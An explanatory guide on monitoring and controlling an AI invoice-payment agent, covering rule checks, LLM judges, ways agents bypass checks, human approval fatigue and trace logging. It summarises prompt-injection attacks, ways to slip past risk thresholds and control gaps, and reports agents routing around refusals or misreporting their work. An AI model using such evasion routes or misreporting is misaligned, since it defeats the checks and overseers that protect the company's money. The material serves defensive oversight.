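A rule about past events is useful only if the trace contains those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this by applying rules to recorded traces from two public test sets, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read during banking, travel and office tasks. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the calls together do damage.

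The team wrote five general rules, including ones that require prior approval for deletions, payments, and sending data outside the company. An existing monitoring program then applied the rules to the recordings, without running an agent or a language model. On runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent). On STAC, they flagged the final harmful step in 71.8 percent of the chains.

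The results were most extreme on the banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved, and a simple list of risky actions would have produced the same alerts. If the wholesaler's purchasing system records each approval with a time, an amount and an invoice number, the same kind of rule will not flag properly approved payments.

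Rules about the source of a value worked better, but attackers could manipulate them. By planting one line of text, an attacker could get past a simple version of these rules in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A version that tied each value to the lookup that produced it withstood this attack without raising more false alarms. The wholesaler's payment program already avoids this problem for account numbers because it takes them only from the supplier's record.

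Replaying recorded traces makes it easy to compare rules on identical behaviour, but it can't show whether an agent would respond to a refusal by asking for approval, giving up, or looking for a way around the rule. The 29.3 percent therefore doesn't measure lost work, since some of those agents might have finished the task after a short delay. An alert in a recording also doesn't always mean that a live check would have prevented the attack. Kekatos and colleagues found that the first alert came before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7 percent. In the second group, a live check would prevent the attack only if it held that call.

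### Models that judge risk

Some warning signs are hard to write as rules. A packaging supplier might send an invoice for "strategic advisory services" with a note that the finance director has already agreed and that payment is urgent. Every field could be valid, but an experienced bookkeeper would want to ask about the invoice. A language model can assess the meaning of such a message, but it will sometimes be wrong.

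Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinHarness*, combine fixed scores with two language models that act as judges. The system has three components:

1. The Query Monitor scores each message from the user. An amount above 100,000 yuan adds to the score, and pressure or text that resembles a prompt injection raises it sharply. It also compares the message with earlier ones, for example to notice a reference to an approval that never happened. This part uses no language model.
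2. The Tool Monitor scores each tool call before it runs. Reading data scores low. Changing important data without first verifying anything scores much higher.
3. The Cascade takes the higher of the two scores as the risk of the current step and adds up the risks of the last five steps. If the sum exceeds 1.0, GPT-4o judges the call. Otherwise the cheaper GPT-4o mini does.

Adding up the scores helps catch attacks spread over several steps. In one example, a fake trade scored only 0.22 at each of five steps. The sum was 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, so only the last call went to the stronger judge.

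Suppose the invoice agent's actions score 0.10 for reading a document, 0.55 for drafting a ledger entry and 0.80 for requesting a payment. If the agent drafts an entry after four reads, the last five steps add up to 0.95 and the cheaper judge reviews the draft. If it then requests the payment, the last five steps add up to 1.65 and the stronger judge reviews the request.

The judge receives the current call, the scores, and at most two earlier steps, so its input doesn't keep growing with the trace. It labels the call safe, uncertain or unsafe. The system blocks calls labeled unsafe. If the label is uncertain, the system adds the warning signs to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides whether to continue, refuse, change its plan or ask a person.

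Jia and colleagues tested the system on FinVault, a set of simulated financial tasks with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. The agent itself ran on GPT-4o mini. The table compares several arrangements, including an adaptation of InferAct, another system that checks actions in advance:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 107 | Legitimate requests approved, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 41 | 44 |
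| Cheaper judge on every call | 28 | 38 |
| Stronger judge on every call | 19 | 39 |
| FinHarness, choosing between judges | 16 | 42 |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 9 | 40 |
| InferAct, adapted | 1 | 9 |

FinHarness stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the agent approved two fewer legitimate requests. But the agent approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests even without a check, so the results are weak evidence of how much legitimate work the check would block with a better agent. The team ran each case once, and the difference between 16 and 19 successful attacks could easily be chance. InferAct's result shows why a company needs to look at both columns, since a check can stop nearly every attack by refusing nearly everything.

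Choosing between judges mainly saves money. FinHarness called the stronger judge 138 times, compared with 646 times when it always used that judge. Jia and colleagues didn't record the amount of text or the full cost, so the actual saving is unknown.

The wholesaler already knows which calls are hard to undo, so it may be simpler to save money by sending only those to the stronger judge. Suppose the stronger judge costs 2 cents a call and the cheaper one 0.2 cents. Sending all 5,000 daily calls to the stronger judge would cost €100, while sending it a fifth of them and the rest to the cheaper judge would cost €28. If the agent makes one payment and sends one email per invoice, the stronger judge could review all 400 of these calls for €8, and fixed rules could cover the rest.

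The judges also made mistakes that a rule could have prevented. In one attack, a message gave the agent a ready-made tool call to change an audit record, with "data entry error correction" as the reason. The stronger judge accepted the explanation and let several changes through. In another attack, someone requested executives' pay data for an audit that covered only branch transactions. The cheaper judge approved the first request, and the accumulated risk never got high enough to involve the stronger judge. A program could have compared the requested data with the audit's declared scope.

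In a larger set of recorded attacks, six of 24 direct attacks of this kind succeeded against FinHarness, compared with two of 24 against the cheaper judge alone. Jia and colleagues warn that they didn't test attackers who know the scores and the threshold. Such an attacker could try to keep the risk of each step low enough to avoid the stronger judge.

### When blocking an action doesn't make the task safe

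A task can still go wrong even when a check blocks one bad action after another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this problem the verifier tax. In one study on τ-bench, checks blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often found another unsafe route.

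Suppose the check on the invoice agent misses 6 percent of unsafe requests, and the agent tries a different unsafe request after each refusal. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 percent. With only three attempts, it is 17 percent. The wholesaler should therefore let the agent retry once or twice, then reassign the invoice to a queue for a person to handle.

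A refusal can also help the agent by including the next step. For example, "No goods receipt: ask the warehouse, and do not pay until it confirms delivery" is more useful than "Payment denied". Agent-C, also tested on τ-bench, led the model to a permitted call instead of leaving it with an error, which may partly explain why it increased the number of completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues say that the verifier tax rests on a single study and needs independent replication, so the 5 percent figure shouldn't be treated as typical. The finding is still a good reason to measure how many invoices the agent pays correctly from start to finish, as well as how many bad calls the check blocks.

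### Actions that never reach the check

A check can only refuse actions that pass through it. Suppose the wholesaler checks every call to its payment tool, but the agent can also run code. The agent could then bypass the check by writing a payment file to a folder whose contents another program sends to the bank at midnight.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a way to measure such gaps. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls over a network, direct internet connections, background programs and scheduled jobs. It also describes eight arrangements of controls, from no control to a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

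To test an arrangement, guardscope sends 15 actions through a real agent harness. No language model takes part, so the actions are the same in every run. A separate sensor in the kernel records what the computer did. The program then compares this record with the control's log and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block. Before each test, the program sends one action that the control must refuse, and the test starts only if the control refuses it. This avoids mistaking a control that isn't running properly for one with poor coverage.

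The results depended mostly on where the control was:

| Position of the control | What it checked | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tools | Calls to those tools | Calls to local tools, file changes, new processes, direct network connections, access to credentials |
| Inside the harness | Calls to both kinds of tool | File changes, new processes, direct network connections, access to credentials |
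| Kernel, using the product ActPlane | Seven of the eight other actions | All seven tool calls and one network message |

Adding a gateway to a check inside the harness gave more detail about some calls but didn't cover any more actions. Blocking the agent's direct network access helped more, because it prevented both direct connections in the test. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement outside the kernel, but they tested only four of the paths and based their conclusions about the others on analysis of the designs. A "checked" action may still be harmful, because guardscope doesn't measure whether the control made the right decision.

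The best place to check payments is the program that holds the bank login. If no other program can send a transfer and no folder feeds payments to the bank, every payment request has to pass that check. Emails and deletions don't go through this program, so the mail server and the database need their own checks. The invoice agent also doesn't need to run code, and removing that ability would close off most ways around the checks.

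### Choose the check and decide how it fails

If a company can state a condition exactly, it should use a rule to check it. The invoice agent needs rules for the amount, the order, the goods receipt, the approval, the bank details and earlier payments. These rules run in milliseconds and produce the same result every time. A model is useful for the remaining checks, such as whether the description on an invoice makes sense for that supplier or whether an outgoing email makes a promise. The rules should run first, and the model should never be able to override a rejection, so that even a misled model can approve only payments that have passed every rule.

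Translating a policy into exact rules is error-prone. Kamath and colleagues report that advanced models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules, but Dantas and colleagues cite a test with a different formal language in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations had the right meaning. As with payment limits, the company can try each new rule on past invoices. If the rule would have blocked 400 valid invoices last month or let through a known duplicate, it is probably wrong.

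The company must also decide what happens when the check breaks or doesn't respond in time. A check that fails open lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed blocks it. If the wholesaler's payment check is down for two hours and fails closed, about 50 invoices have to wait. If it fails open, the agent could lose up to €400,000 without exceeding its limits, by making 80 payments of €5,000 each. The payment check should therefore fail closed. A check on reading purchase orders can usually fail open, because at worst the agent reads one it didn't need.

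The wholesaler has to make the same decision when a check gives an uncertain answer. Jia and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, a publicly available set of checks. It often recommended human review but, in the attack tests, never blocked an action by itself. When the system treated these recommendations as warnings and let the agent continue, 43 of 107 attacks succeeded and the agent approved 54 of 107 legitimate requests. If every recommendation had stopped the task, only six attacks would have succeeded, but approvals would have fallen to 28. Jia and colleagues calculated these last two figures from recordings of the original runs, so they don't show how the agent would have reacted to being stopped. The wholesaler could send uncertain payments to a person, as long as there are few enough for that person to review properly.

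## Decide which actions a person must approve

A person can notice problems that no rule covers, but has time to check only a few payments a day carefully. The wholesaler therefore has to choose which of the invoice agent's actions must wait for approval.

### Stakes, reversibility and reach

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (Partnership on AI, September 2025) gives three factors for deciding how closely to watch an agent: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as combining tools freely or remembering earlier sessions.

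For six of the invoice agent's actions, the factors might work out like this:

| Action | Stakes | Can the company undo it? | What the agent can reach | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a purchase order | Low | Nothing to undo | One system, read only | No |
| Drafting a ledger entry | Low | Yes | Drafts only | No |
| Paying a matched €1,500 invoice from an established supplier | Moderate | Only if the supplier cooperates | The account number on file | No, if the automatic checks pass |
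| Paying an invoice above €5,000 | High | Only if the supplier cooperates | The account number on file | Yes |
| Paying a new payee or a changed account | High, even for small amounts | Rarely, if the payee is a fraudster | An account the company has never paid | Yes |
| Accepting a price or contract terms by email | High, because the terms may last for years | Not without a dispute | Any supplier on file | Yes |

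The framework classes all financial transactions as irreversible, so all 200 daily payments need strong controls, but not necessarily human approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit level of oversight to each type of risky action, including transfers, deletions and outside messages. An automatic check can be enough for a small payment to a familiar account.

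The fourth column also depends on the permissions the company has already set. For example, if the agent could edit supplier records, the action in the third row would need approval too. Restricting the agent's access therefore reduces the number of actions a person must approve.

### The staffing sum

The agent finishes 25 invoices an hour, or 200 in an eight-hour day. If an approver spends three minutes on each invoice, they can approve only 160 in that time, so 40 are still waiting at the end of the day.

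Suppose that 5 percent of 200 daily invoices exceed €5,000 and another 3 percent go to new payees or changed accounts. That makes 16 approvals a day, which take 48 minutes at three minutes each. If the ten large invoices average €8,000 and the other six average €1,000, the approver checks 8 percent of the invoices but 29 percent of the money paid out. Three minutes is enough to compare documents but not to phone a supplier. If each approval took 15 minutes to allow for a call, the 16 approvals would take four hours.

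Nobody looks at the other 184 invoices, worth €214,000, before the agent pays them. The automatic checks should stop duplicates and invoices without a goods receipt, but several errors could still get through:

- A warehouse worker records 100 boxes when only 90 arrived.
- A buyer agrees to an inflated price, so the invoice matches a bad order.
- A supplier adds €4 to every invoice, just inside the €5 tolerance.
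- A supplier splits a €9,000 job into two orders and two invoices of €4,500.
- A consultant bills for hours that nobody can count.

An approver who spent three minutes on each of these invoices wouldn't catch all the errors either. For example, a person would be no more likely than a program to notice that the delivery record is false.

### How well people perform as approvers

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask a user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, which more strongly suggests that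 they approve commands carelessly, though people may simply disagree more often about plans.

Anthropic also reports a direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so much.

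An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Human review adds very little when a person reads the same request that a program checks, but with less attention.

The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a bookkeeper handling company money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automatic check would become the default. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is a good reason not to give one person 200 approval requests to review a day.

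Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is another problem. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request of the day. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a hidden note in a CV distorted the agent's choice of candidate. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything wrong, and in some scenarios experts did worse than other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that when people delegate a task, their attention shifts from whether it is safe to whether it is done.

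A tidy record of the agent's work can make this worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. One employee asked it for a pizza and some side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the employee believed it, but the cart contained only two. The team later tested a redesigned display on 12 people, who found errors faster but did not make meaningfully more accurate decisions, and were more confident when they missed an error. Participants often justified a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These groups are too small for precise estimates, but the finding matters for accounting, where an agent can easily produce a neat list of checks it claims to have made.

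Approvers' own impressions of how carefully they checked are a poor measure of their work, because only finding and fixing defects protects the company's money. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect.

### What makes an approval informative

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approver needs to see. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a short approval request doesn't reveal the problem.

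Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
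| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The final drop, from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, could be chance, since each display had only 20 users. The last display also didn't help with harm that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest displays. Real approvers rarely see a harmful request, so they would probably be less alert than these users.

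At the wholesaler, the person approving a payment first needs evidence that the agent didn't write. The approval screen should take the order, the goods receipt and the supplier's bank details directly from the company's systems and show them beside the agent's summary. It should also show the exact amount and account number, and the approval should lapse if either changes.

The approval screen should state the consequence of an action in money. Suppose the agent asks to pay €7,200 for packaging. The invoice matches its order, but it is the third such invoice this month, and the company normally orders once. An approver who sees only "Pay invoice 5102, €7,200" could take the payment for routine, as with each of the other two. "This brings packaging costs this month to €21,600, compared with a usual €7,200" gives the approver a reason to ask about the extra orders.

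The approver must also be able to refuse without difficulty. If refusing means an argument with the supplier and an hour of extra work, people will approve. A refusal should move the invoice to a queue that someone else handles, and nobody should judge the approver by how many invoices they clear. A refusal must also stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

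In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the fullest displays also took at least twice as long as those with the short description. The extra time comes to roughly five minutes a day for 16 approvals and an hour for 200. The wholesaler can collect requests for two fixed sessions a day so they don't interrupt other work. The payment program should treat a request as refused if nobody answers it in time.

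Finally, the approver shouldn't be the person who set the task. A buyer who ordered the goods wants the supplier paid, and a manager who told the agent to clear all overdue invoices wants them cleared. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a similar reason for using a separate model to review OpenAI's coding agent: an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The experiments here didn't test this with human approvers, so the case for it rests mainly on accounting's long use of segregation of duties.

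### Fewer approvals or more

The most obvious argument for requiring fewer approvals is that agents can work faster. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed a person's permission. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so it had to stop and ask a person only three times.

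Too many requests can also lead people to switch the approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of them the same reports, the requests gave too little information to judge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

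This approach suits code better than payments because a programmer can test code before anyone uses it, while a bank transfer may become irreversible before anyone intervenes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls were irreversible, and nearly half of all calls came from software engineering. In every 25 calls, the invoice agent makes one payment and sends one email, so 8 percent of its calls are hard to undo, ten times Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance than in software engineering.

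Asking less often does not guarantee more attention either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of these excessive actions. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and left people only ten decisions, but they approved 46 percent of the excessive actions. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter. A third group could set their own rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. If the wholesaler already knows that its agent should never accept contract terms, it should forbid this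 outright instead of asking a person each time.

Some approvals are worth keeping, mainly because automatic checks miss mistakes and someone needs to answer for large payments. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone too far. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Approval also makes a named employee responsible for the decision, though this is only fair if that employee had the information and time to refuse.

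A simple calculation can turn these considerations into a threshold. If a review costs c, a share p of payments are wrong after the automatic checks, the approver catches a share d of them, and the company would permanently lose a share s of the money, then a review pays for itself when the payment is larger than

c / (p × d × s).

At €40 an hour, three minutes of an approver's time costs €2. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, the approver catches half of the errors, and the company loses 80 percent of the money when an error gets through, the threshold is €5,000. If 2 percent of payments to new payees are wrong, their threshold is only €250, so it makes sense for a person to review nearly all of them. But if the approver catches only 13.6 percent of errors, as the testers did, the threshold for ordinary payments rises to about €18,400. Lowering the threshold to catch more errors can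 therefore increase losses if the extra requests make the approver less attentive to the large ones.

The calculation also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect errors, but a dishonest supplier who learns about it will send invoices for €4,900. The wholesaler can add four randomly chosen small invoices to the 16 daily approvals, which brings the work to an hour a day. If the supplier sends one false invoice every day, the approver has about a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one within 21 working days.

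## Record the agent's steps and review them

At the wholesaler, a person now reviews about 20 of the 200 daily invoices before they are paid. The other 180 go through automatic checks only. If one of those payments is wrong, staff need the trace to work out what happened, and a monitor that reads traces may catch the error before a supplier or an auditor does.

### What a usable trace contains

Someone who knows nothing about a payment should be able to work out from its trace who started it, what the agent had read and what it did. The trace therefore needs:

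- the person or program that gave the agent the task
- the agent's identity, including the versions of its model, instructions and tools
- the inputs, such as the email and the invoice
- every tool call with its parameters and result, including calls that a check refused
- every approval, with the approver's name, the time and the exact action
- the number of tokens used and their cost.

It is easy to forget to record which version of the agent took each step. Suppose someone edits the agent's instructions on Tuesday and a supplier reports an overpayment on Friday. If the overpayment began with the new version, staff can start by rechecking the invoices the agent has handled since Tuesday.

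This is a shortened trace for the €1,500 packaging invoice, without most of the 25 tool calls:

| Time | Written by | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Queue program | Task assigned | Invoice 4471, to invoice agent version 3.2 |
| 09:14:09 | Harness | Invoice read | Packaging supplier, order 8812, €1,500 |
| 09:14:31 | Harness | Order read | 100 boxes, €1,500 |
| 09:14:44 | Harness | Goods receipt read | 100 boxes delivered |
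| 09:15:50 | Harness | Payment requested | Invoice 4471, €1,500 |
| 09:15:50 | Payment program | Payment allowed | Order and receipt match, buyer approved yesterday, no earlier payment |
| 09:15:52 | Payment program | Transfer sent | €1,500 to the account on file |
| 09:16:15 | Harness | Email sent | "We have paid invoice 4471 in full" |
| 09:16:20 | Harness | Task ended | 25 tool calls, 650,000 tokens, €1.30 |
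| 18:00:00 | Bank statement program | Payment confirmed | €1,500 left the account |

The second column matters most in a dispute. The harness recorded the email accurately, but the agent wrote the text, so the record proves only that the agent claimed to have paid. The agent might have sent the same email if the transfer had failed. The evidence of payment comes from the payment program and the bank statement.

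The same applies to the text the agent produces while working and to any explanation it gives later. Both are worth storing as leads, but staff should check them against a record that another program wrote.

### Keep the log where the agent can't change it

The harness and the payment program should write to the log with their own logins, and the agent should have no credentials for the log. Even without bad intentions, an agent told to clean up errors might delete the records of its failed payment attempts, which an investigator would want to see.

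The log should also accept only new records and make tampering visible. A common method is to store a hash with each record. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the record and the previous hash. If someone changes €15,000 to €1,500 in an old record, the record no longer matches its hash. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate that hash and every later one, so the company should send the latest hash to a separate account each evening.

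Guda and colleagues' design for regulated financial companies numbers the records in each case consecutively, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. The system also writes one record before a tool call and another when the call finishes. If the payment program crashes in between, the log shows a payment that began but has no result, and staff know to check with the bank before anyone tries again.

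Numbering can't reveal an action that never reached the logging software, such as a payment file that the agent leaves in a folder for the bank. Companies therefore need to prevent agents from bypassing the log as well as the checks.

### What a company must be able to prove

Guda and colleagues describe a credit-product deployment whose logs of agents' tool calls lacked the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected application couldn't reliably find the documents and policies behind the decision. The team made every tool accept and pass on the case number, which meant changing and retesting all of them. Afterwards, internal auditors could reconstruct the tool calls for any case.

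The paper turns this experience into five runtime control invariants, which are conditions that must hold for every case:

| Invariant | Condition | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every consequential step carries the same case identifier | The invoice number appears on refused payments and emails too |
| Least-privilege tool access | The agent uses only the tools allowed for its role and task | No trace contains a change to bank details |
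| Current-policy grounding | Every step that depends on a policy uses the approved version now in force | The payment check records which price tolerance it applied |
| Inference-boundary redaction | The model receives only extracted fields, without personal data | The model sees an order number and an amount, but not a sole trader's home address |
| Decision-evidence reconstruction | The company can rebuild the whole basis of a decision from the case identifier | "4471" is enough to find everything in the trace above |

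The invoice agent doesn't meet the fourth condition because it reads whole emails and PDFs. The wholesaler would need another program to extract the fields first, and more invoices would go to a person because the relevant information would be outside those fields.

Given only a case number, a company must be able to show which tools the agent used, which policy it applied, what information the model received and which factors decided the outcome. It must also show that the agent could not have exceeded its authority, so it should keep past permission settings along with the traces. In consumer credit, this evidence matters partly because US law entitles rejected applicants to accurate reasons for the decision.

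A program checks these conditions before the decision takes effect. It labels the evidence complete, incomplete or failed, and sends the case to a person unless the evidence is complete. Guda and colleagues prove that the label is "complete" exactly when all five conditions hold. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call goes through the recorded route, that nobody can alter the log, and that the permissions and policy records are correct. A decision with complete evidence can still be wrong, such as a payment based on a false delivery record.

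The deployment's most serious failure also involved a well-documented mistake. Compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still waiting for sign-off. The agents kept applying the old version, and internal auditors, rather than the monitoring, caught the problem. The paper is inconsistent about whether the sign-off step caused this delay or was added later as part of the remedy. Its proposed fix is to send affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for sign-off.

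The wholesaler could have the same problem. Suppose it lowers its price tolerance from €5 to €2 on Monday morning, but the payment program doesn't receive the change until Thursday morning. The agent processes 600 invoices under the old rule. If each trace records the version of the rule that the agent used, a program can find all 600 in seconds.

The institution's records are confidential, so outsiders can't check this account. But a company that is still designing its tools can easily add the case number as a precaution, and adding it later would be difficult.

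### The OpenTelemetry conventions

One payment produces records in the harness, the payment program and the model provider's systems. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for a shared format so that monitoring can work across all of them. The most developed candidate is probably OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common ways to record what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. A span for the agent's whole task can contain smaller spans for each model call and tool call.

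OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover most of what the invoice agent needs.

| Information | Field | Does software record it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, if available |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` | Yes, if available |
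| Tokens used | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool call's parameters and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Instructions and messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |

With the default settings, a trace of the packaging payment could show that the agent requested a payment and how long the call took, but not the supplier or the amount. The wholesaler has to switch on those fields. The fields for a tool call also don't include an approval or the person who gave the task, so the wholesaler has to add fields for both. It should add the invoice number too, because OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier covers only one session and the agent may work on a disputed invoice over several sessions.

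The conventions are usable but unfinished. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository. The software company TrueFoundry reports that, as of 21 August 2026, the repository had no official release and the conventions were still classed as "Development". The database company Greptime (2026) lists AI-related changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including one that replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

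If an update renames a field in the wholesaler's logs, an alert that searches for the old name can silently stop working. Older software should keep using the old names unless someone switches on the new ones, so a company may have both in its logs. It should choose one version of the names, convert the rest to it, and test its alerts after each update.

Support for the format is spreading anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that exports traces in it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents write much of the code that produces such records. A separate tool compares the output with the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. A format check is useful,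 but it doesn't verify that the amount in a record matches the amount that left the bank.

### What full logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would face impractical storage and processing costs. They recommend recording less detail and focusing on high-risk agents. Storage is a smaller problem for the wholesaler. If each of 25 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the finished history for each invoice is 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes of text. At 200 invoices a day, that is 40 megabytes a day, or 10 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days.

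The company could easily store much more by accident, because the harness resends the whole history at each step. A log of every prompt would contain 650,000 tokens per invoice and grow by 130 gigabytes a year, so the company should store each new piece only once. Scanned documents will take more space than text, and monitoring services that charge by volume may cost far more than the disks.

Sampling, or keeping only some of the records, is common in computer networks. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of logging one packet in a thousand. Sampling is fine for measuring average response times but poor for investigating payments. If the wholesaler made two wrong payments a day and kept one trace in 100, it would keep the trace of a wrong payment about once every 50 working days. It should keep every trace that involves money, a deletion or an outside message, and save effort on the review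 instead.

Privacy is a better reason to limit full logging. Traces can contain names, bank details and private emails, and logging them creates another copy that someone could steal. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends that software not record instructions and messages by default. For live systems with sensitive data, it suggests storing the content elsewhere under separate access rules and putting only a reference in the trace. IT staff can then see that a call failed without being able to read any invoice it contained. The company should also remove passwords and access tokens before storing anything. It should delete full texts sooner than the basic record of payments and approvals, as far as its legal duties allow.

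### Alerts with fixed thresholds

The simplest monitor is a program that raises an alert when a number crosses a threshold or a particular event occurs. For the invoice agent, useful alerts include:

- more than 100 tool calls on one invoice
- a usage cost above €5 on one invoice, which the agent reaches after about 50 calls
- the first use of a tool, or the first message to an unfamiliar domain
- a payment request with no result after a minute
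- no new records for ten minutes during working hours.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes standard measurements of token use and duration that can supply some of these numbers. An alert for first-time actions might have revealed Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip within minutes instead of after two months.

The last alert covers the monitoring itself. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The invoice agent normally makes about 100 tool calls in ten minutes, so ten minutes with no logged calls during the day probably means that the agent or the log has failed.

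Fixed alerts are easy to run and explain, but someone has to think of each one in advance. They also miss errors that look ordinary. For example, an agent might record a cleaning invoice as paid just to make the books match the bank balance, while using familiar tools, making 25 calls and costing €1.30, none of which is unusual.

### Comparison with past behaviour

A statistical monitor learns normal patterns from earlier traces and flags deviations. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) announces a product that does this for performance, behaviour and cost. The announcement contains no detection or false alarm rates, so a buyer would have to measure them.

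This method is best at catching changes that are visible only across many traces. For example, an agent that has always read the goods receipt might, after a model update, skip this step on 10 percent of invoices. Each trace may look acceptable by itself, and the payment program still checks the receipt. But 20 skipped receipts in a day would stand out and show that the agent had started to rely on the payment program to catch missing goods.

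The monitor should count types of action before it checks their order. Rabanser and colleagues found that the order tends to vary between runs. A monitor that checked for a fixed sequence would therefore raise many false alarms.

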